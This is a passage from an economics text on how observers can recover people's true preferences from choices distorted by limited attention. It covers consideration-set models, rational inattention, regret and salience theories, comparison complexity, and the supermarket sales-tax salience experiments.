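A near-perfect score is also easier to get than it seems. Correcting for a large m moves every choice toward the safe split, and a person who always took exactly the safe split would be perfectly consistent. At m = 10, each corrected choice is only a tenth as far from the safe split as the original, and at least one participant in twenty had an estimate of about 10. Seror checked that people choosing at random from the corrected budgets would almost always contradict themselves. A stricter check would apply the correction to random choices, which would also look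 consistent for large m.

The fall in risk aversion is puzzling for the same reason. If correcting for an m above 1 moves choices toward the safe split, people should look more cautious after the correction. Seror suggests that women and older people stayed near the safe split because they perceived a stronger contrast with it, but in the formula a stronger contrast pushes choices away from the split.

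Seror also studied two years of grocery purchases by 494 households, with a reference point based on each household's past purchases. The average score was already 0.97, so there was less to correct, and the correction raised it to 1.00 after rounding. Consistency is weak evidence in these data, since a household that bought at random would have contradicted itself only about a fifth of the time. In a separate test, Seror assumed that shoppers partly round prices down to whole dollars. The average estimate implies that a price of $4.99 looks like $4.82 to shoppers, but correcting for this bias alone raised the average score only from 0.97 to 0.98.

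The method can detect a distortion only if the distortion makes a person's choices contradict each other, and a constant attention weight never does. When the reference point is zero, the correction divides the amounts of a good by m and multiplies its price by m, so every basket costs the same as before and every contradiction remains. The Sunday viewer's choices are consistent, so an observer who follows Seror's rule would set m to 1 and report no bias.

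## When people overlook whole options or attributes

The Sunday viewer saw both flats but gave quiet too little weight. Another renter might take flat A because flat B is on the second page of the listings and they never get that far. If B were quiet enough, the Sunday viewer would choose it even while giving quiet half its proper weight, but the other renter would still take A because they hadn't seen B.

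Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options that a person notices and compares. Most models of consideration sets assume that people correctly value the options they notice and choose the best of them. Under this assumption, an observer who knew the consideration set could infer that the chosen option was better than everything else in it, but observers rarely know which options a person considered.

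Without some restriction on consideration sets, the options a person notices, an observer can infer nothing about preferences from choices. Suppose a renter takes flat A 73 percent of the time and flat B 27 percent. They might notice only A on 73 percent of occasions and only B on the rest. They would then never compare the two, so they could prefer either flat. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, state more generally that for any choice probabilities and any preference ranking, some pattern of attention fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner fits any behaviour in much the same way.

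### Removing an option that the person didn't notice

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) proposed a restriction called an attention filter, which requires that removing an option a person does not notice leaves their consideration set unchanged.

For example, a website lists flats P, Q and R in that order, and a renter reads about only the first two that are still available. The renter likes R best, then P, then Q.

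| Flats available | Flats the renter reads | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | P, Q | P |
| P, Q | P, Q | P |
| P, R | P, R | R |
| Q, R | Q, R | R |

The observer sees only the left and right columns, which show the renter choosing P over R when Q is available and R over P when Q isn't. A fully attentive renter with a fixed ranking could not make both choices.

Now suppose the observer assumes an attention filter, so removing an option the renter hasn't noticed leaves the consideration set, and therefore the choice, unchanged. Removing Q from the full list changes the choice from P to R, so the renter must have noticed Q in the full list. Since they chose P anyway, they prefer P to Q.

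The observer learns nothing more about the ranking. Three of the six possible rankings put P above Q, and all three fit the choices. R could even be the worst flat, if the renter overlooks whichever of P and Q is paired with it.

Bernheim and Rangel proposed ranking one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule requires no model of attention. This renter never takes Q when R is available, so the rule ranks R above Q. That is correct here, but it would be wrong for a renter who made the same choices and liked R least. Patel notes that Masatlioglu and colleagues found this kind of error in their own model, and that their method can leave the ranking incomplete even when the observer sees choices from many menus.

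### Random attention and attention overload

In the random attention model of Cattaneo, Ma, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2020), the consideration set varies from one occasion to the next. The model assumes that removing an option never lowers the probability that a person considers exactly some set that did not include it. People choose a worse option only when they don't notice the better one, so under this assumption, removing the better option can't make them choose the worse one less often. If the share of Q falls when P is removed, Q must therefore be better than P. As with attention filters, this usually identifies only part of the ranking.

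Under stronger assumptions, choices from every menu can identify both the full preference ranking and the chance that each option is noticed. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) assume that each option has a fixed chance of being noticed, whatever else is available, and that people who notice nothing choose nothing. If someone takes P 60 percent of the time when it is the only option, and Q 50 percent of the time when Q is the only option, those are their chances of noticing each. When both are available, the share of P stays at 60 percent if they prefer P and falls to 30 percent if they prefer Q. This method depends on the assumption that people never turn down everything they notice, because someone who saw P and didn't want it would look inattentive.

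Neither of these models fits someone who notices only one product in a large supermarket but looks at everything in a small shop. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2024) instead assume that removing options from a menu never makes people notice the remaining ones less often.

Under attention overload, the observer can infer from the reversal that the renter prefers R to P. The renter took P from the full list, so they noticed it there and must also notice it when only P and R are available, but they took R. Under the attention filter, the observer could infer from the same reversal that the renter prefers P to Q. A renter who reads the first two listings satisfies both restrictions, and an observer who assumes both can recover the whole ranking, with R first, P second and Q last.

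Cattaneo and colleagues give an invented example with four products, in which the most popular is the worst. The table shows how often people choose each one.

| Products available | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| 2, 3, 4 | – | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 1, 2 | 90% | 10% | – | – |

Four products can be ranked in 24 ways. People choose product 2 from the menu of three 20 percent of the time, so they must notice it at least that often when only products 1 and 2 are available. But they choose it from that pair only 10 percent of the time, so they must sometimes notice it and prefer product 1. This leaves 12 rankings. By similar reasoning, product 3 can't be the best of the first three products, and product 4 can't be the best of the last three, which leaves four rankings.

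The last step uses the size of the shares. People must notice product 4 at least 75 percent of the time when choosing among products 2, 3 and 4, yet they never choose it, so they must choose something better at least 75 percent of the time. Product 2 accounts for only 70 percent of choices and product 3 for 30 percent, so both must be better than product 4. Only two rankings are left, 1-2-3-4 and 1-3-2-4.

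We can also infer from the choices how often people notice each product on the full menu. Product 1 is the best, so people choose it whenever they notice it. They choose it 5 percent of the time, so they must notice it exactly that often. They notice products 2 and 3 between 10 and 25 percent of the time, and product 4 at least 75 percent of the time.

To rank products 2 and 3, the observer needs another menu and another assumption. Suppose people choose product 2 over product 3 70 percent of the time when only those two are available. If the observer assumes that people overlook product 3 at most half the time in a menu this small, the observer can conclude that people sometimes compared the two and preferred product 2.

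### Advertisements and recommendations

In the model that Cheung and colleagues published in July 2026, the observer also knows how often advertisements or recommendations display each set of options. Each display has some probability of affecting which options the person considers. If it does, it may replace the options the person would otherwise have considered or just add to them.

If the observer assumes nothing about what people notice on their own, the observer can never rule out that people ignore every display. But the observer can reject exaggerated claims about how often people notice advertising. If every display includes the best option and people choose it only 10 percent of the time, they notice the displays at most 10 percent of the time, because anyone who noticed the best option would take it.

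Cheung and colleagues apply the restriction from the random attention model to people's own attention to show that displays have some minimum effect. Suppose P is better than Q, and any display that takes effect replaces everything else a visitor would consider. A shop displays Q alone to 80 percent of visitors when P is in stock and to 20 percent when P has sold out. The share of visitors who choose Q falls from 50 to 35 percent when P sells out.

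Under the restriction, the disappearance of a better option never makes a worse one less popular, so this fall must come from the displays rather than from people's own attention. The share of visitors shown Q fell by 60 percentage points and sales of Q fell by 15, so the displays must affect which options visitors consider at least a quarter of the time.

Cheung and colleagues also simulated 66,000 sets of choices among five options. On average, the method recovered between five and seven of the ten pairwise preferences, and more when displays drew attention more often. Displays help because they are a source of attention that the observer can see. However, the model itself generated the simulated choices, so these figures show how much choices would reveal if the model were right.

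### Unequal responses to rivals' prices

Shops and insurers change their prices all the time, though most do not remove options as an experiment. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), show how to use price changes to separate noticing an option from liking it.

If people consider every option, standard choice models imply that a $1 rise in the price of one insurance plan moves as many customers to a rival plan as a $1 rise in the rival's price moves in the other direction. This symmetry breaks if some customers are "asleep" and keep last year's plan, but a rise in its price wakes some of them up.

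Say 40 percent of customers are awake and half of them choose the rival plan, which gives it a 20 percent share. A $1 rise in the rival's price moves 0.2 percent of all customers to the old plan. A $1 rise in the old plan's price moves 0.2 percent the other way, but it also raises the proportion who are awake from 40 to 40.4 percent. Half of those newly awake customers choose the rival, which adds another 0.2 points to its share. This extra gain is 1 percent of the rival's 20 percent share, which matches the 1 percent rise in the number of people awake. In general,

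change in log attention = (effect of the old plan's price on the rival's share − effect of the rival's price on the old plan's share) / rival's share,

where each effect is per dollar.

As with the viewings on Sunday and Tuesday, this reveals how attention changes but not its level. The same 1 percent could be a rise from 80 to 80.8 percent. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would consider the other plans if the old plan became expensive enough, and work back from that price to the current one. If the observer assumes a logit formula for attention, two prices for the old plan are enough.

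They extend the argument to people who are awake but overlook some of the plans. Here they assume that the chance of noticing a plan depends only on its own features, and that people notice each plan independently of the others.

The experimenters tested the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from random subsets of a set of ten bookstore goods, with expensive goods shown more often. A logit model that wrongly assumed the students saw all ten goods gave a price coefficient of −0.05 per dollar, compared with −0.17 for a model that used the goods shown on the screen. From the choices alone, the new method gave −0.16 or −0.20, depending on the estimation procedure. Its estimate of how price affected whether a good appeared was also close to the true effect.

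This is good evidence that the method can separate noticing from liking when attention follows the assumed rule. Attention was certain to follow that rule in the experiment, because the experimenters used it to decide what to show. The experiment didn't test whether people's own attention follows the rule.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied 79,286 people with prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. About 94 percent kept the previous year's plan. People's decisions about whether to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to other plans' premiums, which suggests that many were not looking at the other plans.

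A model that assumes full attention could explain so little switching only if changing plans cost people the equivalent of $1,224. When the model allowed for inattention, the estimate fell to $287, and only about 15 percent of people considered any plan other than their own.

The difference matters for a proposal to move people automatically to the cheapest plan and let them opt out. The full-attention model predicts that everyone would switch straight back. The model with inattention predicts that 96 percent of those moved would stay, and that the average person would gain $46 a year after switching costs. If the policy moved only the 24 percent of people who would save more than the cost of switching, each of them would gain about $479. These gains would shrink if the policy prompted people to spend time comparing plans, and the calculation leaves out how insurers might change their prices.

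The method attributes every asymmetry to overlooked options. But in the salience model of Bordalo and colleagues, a shopper can give a dollar more weight on one bottle than on another, so even someone who noticed every bottle could respond asymmetrically. With several rivals, there are more asymmetries than attention effects to estimate, and the observer can use the extra ones as a test, which gives some protection against such mistakes.

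Constant underweighting of an attribute creates no asymmetry for this method to detect. The Sunday viewer's choices respond symmetrically to the two rents, so an observer using the method would conclude that the viewer was fully attentive. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that anyone who notices an option sees all its relevant attributes, and leave inattention to attributes for future work.

### When a high price puts people off looking

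A price rise may well draw attention to a plan that people already pay for. In a shop, a high price may instead lead people to ignore a product. Patel cites survey experiments in which, for about half of the students, a high price affected which smartphones they considered. Patel's November 2025 model describes this second case. In the model, everyone has the same tastes, but each person ignores the good if its price is above their personal limit.

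Patel's method relies mainly on the assumption that everyone values the good equally, which leaves the observer only one value to find. Patel finds it from the price at which the last buyers stop buying. Patel also assumes that some people notice the good at any price. These people stop buying only when the good is no longer worth its price, so the price at which they stop is its value to everyone.

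That further assumption fails in the earlier example of Patel's model, in which demand fell steadily to zero as the price rose to $100. If some people always noticed the good, they would all stop buying at the same price and demand would drop suddenly. Demand fell steadily instead, so even the last buyers may have stopped noticing the good while it was still worth buying. The good could therefore be worth more than $100, which means each person who stops buying loses at least the $60 given earlier.

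A sudden drop in demand would be some evidence for Patel's model over one in which tastes vary smoothly. But a group of attentive people with the same tastes would also produce a drop, even if everyone else's tastes differed. Patel concedes that inferring one person's loss from other people's choices is philosophically unappealing, and recommends checking the results with experiments where possible.

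### Attention to one attribute at a time

Basu Mallik and colleagues published two models in October 2026 in which people may overlook attributes instead of options. Each attribute has an attention level between 0 and 1 and its own ranking of the options.

The multiplicative rule gives each option a number for each attribute and multiplies these numbers together. The number is the attribute's attention level, γ, if the option ranks first on that attribute, and (1 − γ)/(n − 1) otherwise, where n is the number of options. The additive rule gives each option points for its rank on each attribute, from n for the best option down to 1 for the worst. It multiplies the points by γ, averages over the attributes, and divides by the total points available on one attribute.

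Suppose a buyer's attention level is 0.6 for performance and 0.9 for safety. A sports car ranks first on performance and second on safety, a family car ranks second on performance and first on safety, and an old car ranks last on both.

| Choice | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 3% | 30% |
| Family car | 18% | 32.5% |
| Old car | 1% | 12.5% |
| None | 78% | 25% |

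Under the multiplicative rule, the buyer usually chooses no car because none ranks first on both attributes. The additive rule also gives a car credit for ranking second on an attribute.

The additive rule can produce a decoy effect without any change in attention. With only the sports car and the family car available, the buyer chooses the family car more often, by 40 percent to 35. When the choices also include a decoy that is less safe than either car, slower than the sports car and faster than the family car, the original sports car leads by 30 percent to 27.5, because the family car is now last on performance. In the range models, a decoy changes how much attention an attribute gets, but a decoy effect alone doesn't prove that this happened. Neither rule can make a compromise option, one that ranks second on both of two attributes, the most popular choice.

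Under both rules, an observer can uniquely identify the attention levels and the attribute rankings from choices made on one attribute at a time. To measure attention, the observer must assume that a buyer thinking about one attribute is equally likely to take any option offered on its own.

I doubt that this assumption holds for something like safety, since a buyer thinking only about safety has a good reason to refuse a dangerous car. An observer could test the assumption by offering a very safe car and a very unsafe one, each on its own. If buyers took the safe one more often, the refusals would partly reflect dislike, and the acceptance rate would no longer measure attention.

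The additive rule also requires that, when buyers compare two cars on safety alone, they choose the safer one exactly twice as often as the other. This ratio is the same however much safer the car is, whether the difference is one airbag or a failed crash test.

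## Other explanations of the same choices

The methods so far treat a weight that shifts with the menu as a distortion to be removed before giving advice. But the shift could have a sensible cause: studying an option takes effort, a menu can contain information, people may dread regret, and some options are hard to compare. These explanations differ in what they count as the person's utility, so they can lead to opposite advice about the same choices.

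### When attention is costly

Economists speak of rational inattention when people spend attention only where it pays. In the version that Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, a person starts with beliefs about the options and can learn more before choosing, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty that the learning removes. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that such a person's choices follow a modified logit formula:

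P(i) = P⁰_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P⁰_j exp(v_j/λ).

Here v_i is the true value of option i, and λ is the utility the person gives up for each unit of information. P⁰_i is the probability of choosing i, averaged over all the situations the person thinks possible before looking. If these averages are the same for every option, the formula is ordinary logit with μ = 1/λ.

Suppose λ is 1 and the cheaper of two flats is usually the better one, so the person takes the cheaper flat 88 percent of the time. This time the cheaper flat, A, has a value of 3 and B has a value of 4. The odds of choosing A are (0.88/0.12) × exp(−1), or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. This person chooses A as often as the Sunday viewer did, but without a distorted weight on quiet. They looked only briefly because looking harder seldom changes the answer.

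An observer who sees this person choose in many situations can correct for the habit. The log odds of A are 2 on average and 1 in this case. Subtracting the average gives −1, which is the true difference in value divided by λ. The correction works only if the person's expectations match the situations the observer sees.

The utility here is v, as in the attention models, but the effort of learning about the options counts against it. An adviser who already knows that B is quieter should recommend B, but one who makes the person spend three evenings measuring traffic noise may leave them worse off.

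Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed in 2015 how to test for costly attention without assuming Sims's cost formula. Their test requires the observer to know the facts that the chooser could have discovered. Say flat B is quiet half the time and noisy the rest, and the person takes A in 60 percent of the quiet cases and 90 percent of the noisy ones. Let y be the gain from taking B when it is quiet, and x the loss from taking it when it is noisy. If the person uses what they learn sensibly, A must be at least as good as B on average when they take A, so 0.9x ≥ 0.6y. Similarly, B must be at least as good as A on average when they take B, so 0.4y ≥ 0.1x. Together, these mean that y is between 0.25x and 1.5x.

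When the experimenter sets the stakes, choices also put limits on the cost of attention. Suppose someone answers correctly 70 percent of the time for a $1 prize and 80 percent of the time for a $3 prize. The extra ten points of accuracy are worth 10 cents in expected winnings at the $1 prize, which was not enough to justify the extra attention, and 30 cents at the $3 prize, which was. The extra attention must therefore cost them between 10 and 30 cents. If accuracy had fallen when the prize rose, no cost of attention that stays the same across prizes could explain it.

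Xavier Gabaix's sparse-attention model of 2014 applies the same idea to single attributes. In a simple version, a person who gives attribute k the attention weight a_k loses ½(1 − a_k)²θ_k²σ_k² from misjudging the options, where σ_k² is the variance of the attribute. Attention costs κ × a_k. The best attention weight is then

a_k = 1 − κ/(θ_k²σ_k²),

or zero if this number is negative. Like a focuser, the person attends more to attributes that vary more, but does so to avoid costly errors.

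This rule would let an observer recover the true weight, θ. Suppose the decision weight on quiet is ½ when the variance of quiet is 2, and ¾ when the variance is 4. Under the rule, doubling the variance halves the gap between the true weight and the decision weight, so θ − ½ = 2(θ − ¾). The true weight is therefore 1, and κ is also 1.

Identifying the true weights depends on assuming that attention becomes complete when enough is at stake. Someone who has a true weight of 2 and a κ of 4 for quiet, and who habitually halves the attention they give it, would have the same decision weights. The observer can exclude this person by assuming that attention takes the same effort for every attribute. That seems doubtful for rent and quiet, since the listing states the rent but finding out about noise takes a visit.

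### When the menu is informative

People are often unsure how much an attribute should matter to them, and the menu can help them decide. In *Relative Thinking*, Cunningham (2016) points out that a guest whose host offers a poached egg or gruel for breakfast will conclude that the gruel must be pretty good. Kamenica (2008) built a market model on similar reasoning, in which some shoppers know what they want and firms design their product lines for those shoppers, so other shoppers can learn from the products on offer.

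Cunningham describes three such inferences, and each resembles one of the proposed laws of attention only in some menus. First, people may infer from a menu's trade-offs what others find acceptable. In the earlier example, job Y pays $10,000 more than job X but offers ten fewer days off, which suggests that a day off is worth about $1,000. Second, when a shop sells apples in larger quantities at the same unit price, a customer may infer that people want more apples. Third, large numbers in an unfamiliar unit suggest that the unit is small, as when a traveller sees a 10,000-kronor note.

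With two options and two attributes, learning from the trade-off looks like relative thinking, because a wide range of days off implies that each day is worth little. The two explanations make different predictions when the menu also includes a job with the same number of days off as Y but $5,000 less salary. This job is worse than Y and lies within the existing ranges, so a range model predicts no effect on the choice between X and Y. But someone learning from the menu has reason to think that ten days off are worth between $5,000 and $10,000. If they previously valued a day at slightly over $1,000, they might lower their estimate and switch from X to Y.

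On this reading, a person's utility is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, and the shifted weight is their latest estimate of it. An observer who "corrects" the shift throws away information the chooser used. If somebody values a day off at $1,100 before seeing the menu and $900 afterwards, they have changed their mind for a reason, and the observer should normally use $900.

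When a menu has only two options, this kind of learning moves a person's valuation towards the trade-off between them but normally not past it, which an experimenter can check. Someone who starts out valuing a day at $1,100 will still value it at more than $1,000 after seeing only X and Y, and so will still choose X. Such learning therefore cannot explain why some people prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P when they see the options in pairs.

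A more direct test is to tell people that a computer drew the menu at random, so they have nothing to infer from it. Cunningham thinks that menu effects survive in such experiments, though few of them are done well, and suggests that people make these inferences unconsciously even where they don't apply. If so, the same shift in choices could be sensible in a shop and a mistake in the laboratory. An observer who measured it in the laboratory still wouldn't know whether to remove it from a shopper's choices.

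### When people dread regret

An unusually large difference may count for more because the person would really mind having missed it. In regret theory, people comparing two gambles look at each possible state of the world and anticipate how they would feel about the payoff they gave up. Let c(x) be the pleasure of receiving x without having chosen it. In the original theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, the person takes gamble X over gamble Y if

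Σ_s p_s Q(c(x_s) − c(y_s)) ≥ 0,

where p_s is the probability of state s, and Q turns each difference in pleasure into regret or its opposite. If Q is convex for positive differences, one large regret weighs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, attention instead changes the weight of each state. For two gambles the rule is

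Σ_s p_s f(σ(x_s, y_s)) [v(x_s) − v(y_s)] ≥ 0,

where v is the value of a payoff, σ measures how much the two payoffs in a state stand out, and f turns salience into an attention weight.

*A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk* (Herweg and Müller, 2019) shows that, when people choose between two gambles, a salience model makes exactly the same choices as a regret model if Q is increasing, and strictly convex for positive differences. In this salience model, v equals c (shifted so that v(0) = 0) and the attention weight is Q(Δ)/Δ, where Δ is the size of the difference in pleasure. Its salience function satisfies "ordering", meaning that a state becomes more salient when its two payoffs move further apart.

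Bordalo and colleagues also require diminishing sensitivity, which the matching model has if c is strictly concave for gains and strictly convex for losses. Their remaining condition, that salience works the same way for losses as for gains, holds if c is strictly concave for gains and each loss feels a fixed number of times as strong as a gain of the same size.

Conversely, any salience model that satisfies ordering matches a more general regret theory, in which regret can depend on more than the difference in pleasure between the two payoffs. It may not match the original theory. In a common version of salience theory, adding the same small amount to a gain and a loss leaves their salience unchanged, while adding it to two gains lowers their salience. The original theory could reproduce the first fact only if c were a straight line, and the second only if c were curved.

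Lanzani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory*, shows that the theories share a common structure. If a person's choices satisfy completeness, continuity and independence, but not necessarily transitivity, a single function φ(x, y) describes how strongly each pair of payoffs counts, and choices determine φ up to a choice of units. In salience theory, φ is the attention weight times the difference in value, so the observer again learns only the product. In regret theory, φ itself represents what the person cares about.

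An insurance example from He (2024), in *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty*, shows why this matters for advice. There is a 10 percent chance of an accident. With a $20 policy, the person loses $120 in total if the accident happens and $20 if it doesn't. Without the policy, they lose $200 or nothing. Assume that money has constant value to this person and that Q squares each difference. The policy is better by $80 after an accident and worse by $20 otherwise, and the person buys it because

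0.1 × 80² = 640 is more than 0.9 × 20² = 360.

A salience model gives the same two numbers if attention is proportional to the difference in payoffs. Under this model, the person pays four times as much attention to the accident as to the state without one, and acts as if the accident's probability were 31 percent. Their utility depends only on money, and the policy costs them $10 on average, so an adviser should talk them out of buying it. But if they buy it because they would really feel regret, that regret is part of their utility and they are right to buy.

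The same ambiguity affects the focusing model when a menu has only two options, because the range of each attribute is then the two options' difference on that attribute. Multiplying a difference d by its attention weight g(d) is the same as applying a function Q(d) = g(d) × d. So the laptop buyer who pays $936 in instalments instead of $899 now may be attending too much to the $899, or may truly find one large sacrifice worse than 24 small ones. Relative thinking explains this choice less well because it makes Q concave, so large differences count less than proportionally.

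Choices can show that regret theory and salience theory are both wrong. Both predict that changing which payoffs of two gambles occur together affects choices, even if the chances of each payoff stay the same, and they usually predict an effect in the same direction. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2023), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making under risk*, found an effect in the opposite direction, driven by a minority of participants. Some earlier experiments seemed to support salience theory, but they also changed how many states participants saw on the screen (*Salience or event splitting*). An experiment by He with 800 people found some support for both theories on average, but between 39 and 72 percent of participants violated the main predictions.

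### When options are hard to compare

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that people have stable weights but struggle to add up advantages and disadvantages. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = G((U(x) − U(y)) / d(x, y)),

where U is the weighted sum of the attributes, G is an increasing function, and d is the total of all the differences between the options, each counted as positive. The ratio is 1 when x is better on every attribute where they differ, and it approaches 0 when large advantages nearly cancel out.

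Three pairs of flats show the effect. Suppose the true weights on rent and quiet are both 1. The better flat in each pair is then better by exactly one unit, so ordinary logit with μ = 1 predicts that people will choose it 73 percent of the time. The complexity figures below use the parameters Shubatt and Yang estimated for the simpler version of their model.

| Better flat | Worse flat | Ratio | Probability of choosing the better flat |
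|---|---|---|---|
| B (4 quiet) | A (3 rent) | 1/7 | 63% |
| C (2 rent) | D (1 quiet) | 1/3 | 75% |
| E (3 rent, 1 quiet) | A (3 rent) | 1 | 91% |

An observer who wrongly assumed logit noise would conclude from these percentages that the differences in value were about 0.5, 1.1 and 2.3.

On this account, the person's utility is U. People choosing between two options make errors but pick the better one more often than not, so the observer can trust the majority choice but not the size of the majority. Shubatt and Yang prove that such choices identify G exactly and the weights up to their units. But as with ordinary logit, those weights would include any constant distortion by attention.

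To test their model, Shubatt and Yang had people choose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data usage and budget they could see. The plans had two to four kinds of fee, and participants could earn a bonus based on how much money they saved the customer. The experimenters therefore knew the true weights and could count every error. They collected an average of 37 choices on each of 662 pairs of plans.

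People who saw the same pair twice changed their answer about 5 percent of the time when one plan was almost entirely better, and more than four times as often for the hardest trade-offs. Accounting for the amount of money at stake did not change this pattern. Shubatt and Yang also measured how much of the variation in choice rates across pairs each model could explain.

| Model | Variation explained |
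|---|---|
| True weights with logit noise | 0.1% |
| Salience | 0.1% |
| Focusing | 0.1% |
| Relative thinking | 34% |
| Comparison complexity, two parameters | 32% |
| Comparison complexity, three parameters | 36% |
| Relative thinking and comparison complexity combined | 42% |

Salience and focusing did no better than the undistorted model because the best estimate of each distortion was zero. Relative thinking did almost as well as comparison complexity, and the two combined did better than either alone, so each seems to capture something the other misses. The customer's usage fixed the weights, so participants had no reason to learn their own tastes from these menus. Whatever relative thinking captured here was therefore probably error rather than sensible inference.

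The comparison is a little unfair to the attention models, which Shubatt and Yang combined only with logit noise. A model with both distorted weights and complexity noise might do better than a model with only one of them. Working out someone else's phone bill is also largely arithmetic, while a renter who compares quiet with rent has to decide how much each matters.

### What experiments can separate

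Adding a third option distinguishes comparison complexity from the range models. In the comparison complexity account, people who can't easily compare two options rely on comparisons they find easier. Suppose the true weights are equal, flat X offers 1 unit of rent saved and 2 units of quiet, and flat Y offers 2 units of rent saved and 1 unit of quiet. The experimenter also shows a third flat that somebody has already taken. The table adapts an example from Shubatt and Yang, and assumes that the third flat counts towards the ranges.

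| Third flat (rent saved, quiet) | Comparison complexity | Relative thinking | Focusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0.8 | Favours Y | Favours Y | Favours X |
| 1.5, 1.1 | Favours Y | No effect | No effect |
| 0.8, 0.5 | No effect | Favours Y | Favours X |

A third option can also reveal whether an apparent shift in attention is just an unusual but stable taste. Cunningham notes that, for many choices between two goods that differ in price and quality, a fixed utility function makes the same predictions as the salience model. The wine drinker who buys the Australian bottle in the shop and the French one in the restaurant could be choosing the most quality per dollar. The Australian wine offers 2 units per dollar in the shop and the French 1.5, while in the restaurant the Australian offers 0.4 and the French 0.5. But if the shop adds a $30 bottle of quality 30, the salience model predicts a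 switch to the French wine, while someone who wants the most quality per dollar would still buy the Australian.

Researchers can distinguish comparison complexity from regret and salience by changing how people state a gamble's value. Most people would rather have a 94 percent chance of $4.75 than a 19 percent chance of $23.50, yet many put a higher price on the second gamble. Shubatt and Yang suggest that the second gamble is hard to compare with sure amounts, so people price it too close to the middle of the list of prices they are shown. Shubatt and Yang then asked people to value each gamble by naming an equally attractive chance of winning $24, which is easier to do for the second gamble.

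In an experiment with 151 people, the median stated price was $1.50 higher for the long shot, but the median equivalent chance was 28 percentage points higher for the safer gamble. Regret theory and the standard salience explanation both predict that the long shot would also have the higher equivalent chance. The reversal is another reason for an observer not to treat stated prices as a direct measure of utility.

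An experimenter could test whether people overlook payoffs because attention takes effort by raising the stakes, which should make them look more carefully. The effect of a distraction such as bold type could persist at higher stakes, although the extra incentive might help people overcome that too. An experimenter could test for regret by promising people that they will never learn what the rejected gamble would have paid. This should weaken the fear of regret without making the payoffs less noticeable when people choose.

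But where salience theory and regret theory overlap, no number of choices between two gambles can distinguish them. Lanzani suggests adding evidence from the brain. Another approach is to ask people whether they regard their own choices as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), participants first said which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow and then chose between lotteries. Many changed choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Benjamin and colleagues had 596 Cornell students reconsider hypothetical retirement investments, and the revised choices fitted all the rules better except one related to regret.

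A later experiment, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), found less support for treating violations as errors. About a quarter of participants broke a rule in a way the researchers could clearly classify, and nearly 70 percent of these violations were intentional. This is some evidence that people sometimes prefer options that break the rules, as regret theory allows. But a person whose attention is still on the accident may defend buying the insurance just as firmly as one who would regret going without it.

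## Evidence from outside ordinary choices

Asking people to reconsider a choice helps only if their attention has shifted since they made it. An observer who wants firmer evidence needs another way to determine either the attention weights or the true weights. Researchers have looked for one in price tags, the arithmetic of insurance, eye movements and the time people take to decide. One objection to much of this work is that drawing attention to a neglected attribute may lead people to give it too much weight.

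### Taxes on the tag and taxes at the till

The sales-tax study used as its benchmark how people shop when they can see the tax. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran the experiment at a Californian supermarket, where the till normally added a tax of 7.375 percent. For three weeks in 2006, they put a second tag, showing the total price with tax, below the usual one on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants.

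Average weekly sales per category of these products fell by 1.3 units, while sales of similar toiletries without new tags rose by 0.84. In two other stores, sales of the same two groups changed by almost the same amount. After subtracting these trends, Chetty and colleagues estimated that the tags cut sales by 2.2 units from a base of 29, or 7.6 percent.

To turn this into an attention weight, let a be the weight on a dollar of tax relative to a dollar of the shelf price. With ordinary tags, shoppers respond as if the tax were a × 7.375 percent. If the new tags make them respond to all of it, the tags add the missing part, (1 − a) × 7.375 percent. A price rise of 1 percent cuts sales of these products by an estimated 1.59 percent, so

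1.59 × (1 − a) × 7.375 = 7.6,

which gives a = 0.35. The figure is rough. Other researchers found price responses between 1 and 1.5 for similar products at the same chain, and a response of 1 would put the attention weight at about zero.

The objection about prompting partly applies here. Hundreds of new tags could have discouraged people from buying for reasons unrelated to tax, and Chetty and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the two effects. If the clutter of tags caused 2 of the 7.6 percentage points, the attention weight would be 0.52. To check whether people understood the tags, they showed students a photograph of the shelf and asked them to write down the bill for two products. The share who came within 25 cents of the correct total was 18 percent with ordinary tags and 75 percent with the new ones.

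The second test used changes in beer taxes, without any prompt. Most American states tax beer in two ways, with an excise tax that is included in the shelf price and a sales tax that is added at the till. States changed these taxes at different times between 1970 and 2003. When the excise tax raised the price by 1 percent, people drank 0.87 percent less beer. The same increase from the sales tax reduced beer drinking by only 0.20 percent, which implies an attention weight of 0.23. Sales tax also raises the price of things people might buy instead of beer, and a generous allowance for this raises the weight to 0.38. The difference between the effects of the two taxes was still there after three years.

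So shoppers neglect sales tax even when nobody has put up new tags, but how much they neglect it is less certain. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016) calculate rough standard errors of 0.18 for the supermarket estimate and 0.67 for an estimate from the alcohol data.

Both tests assume that people respond correctly to a price they can see, so neither can show whether shoppers give price as a whole the right weight against a deodorant's quality.

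### Differences between people

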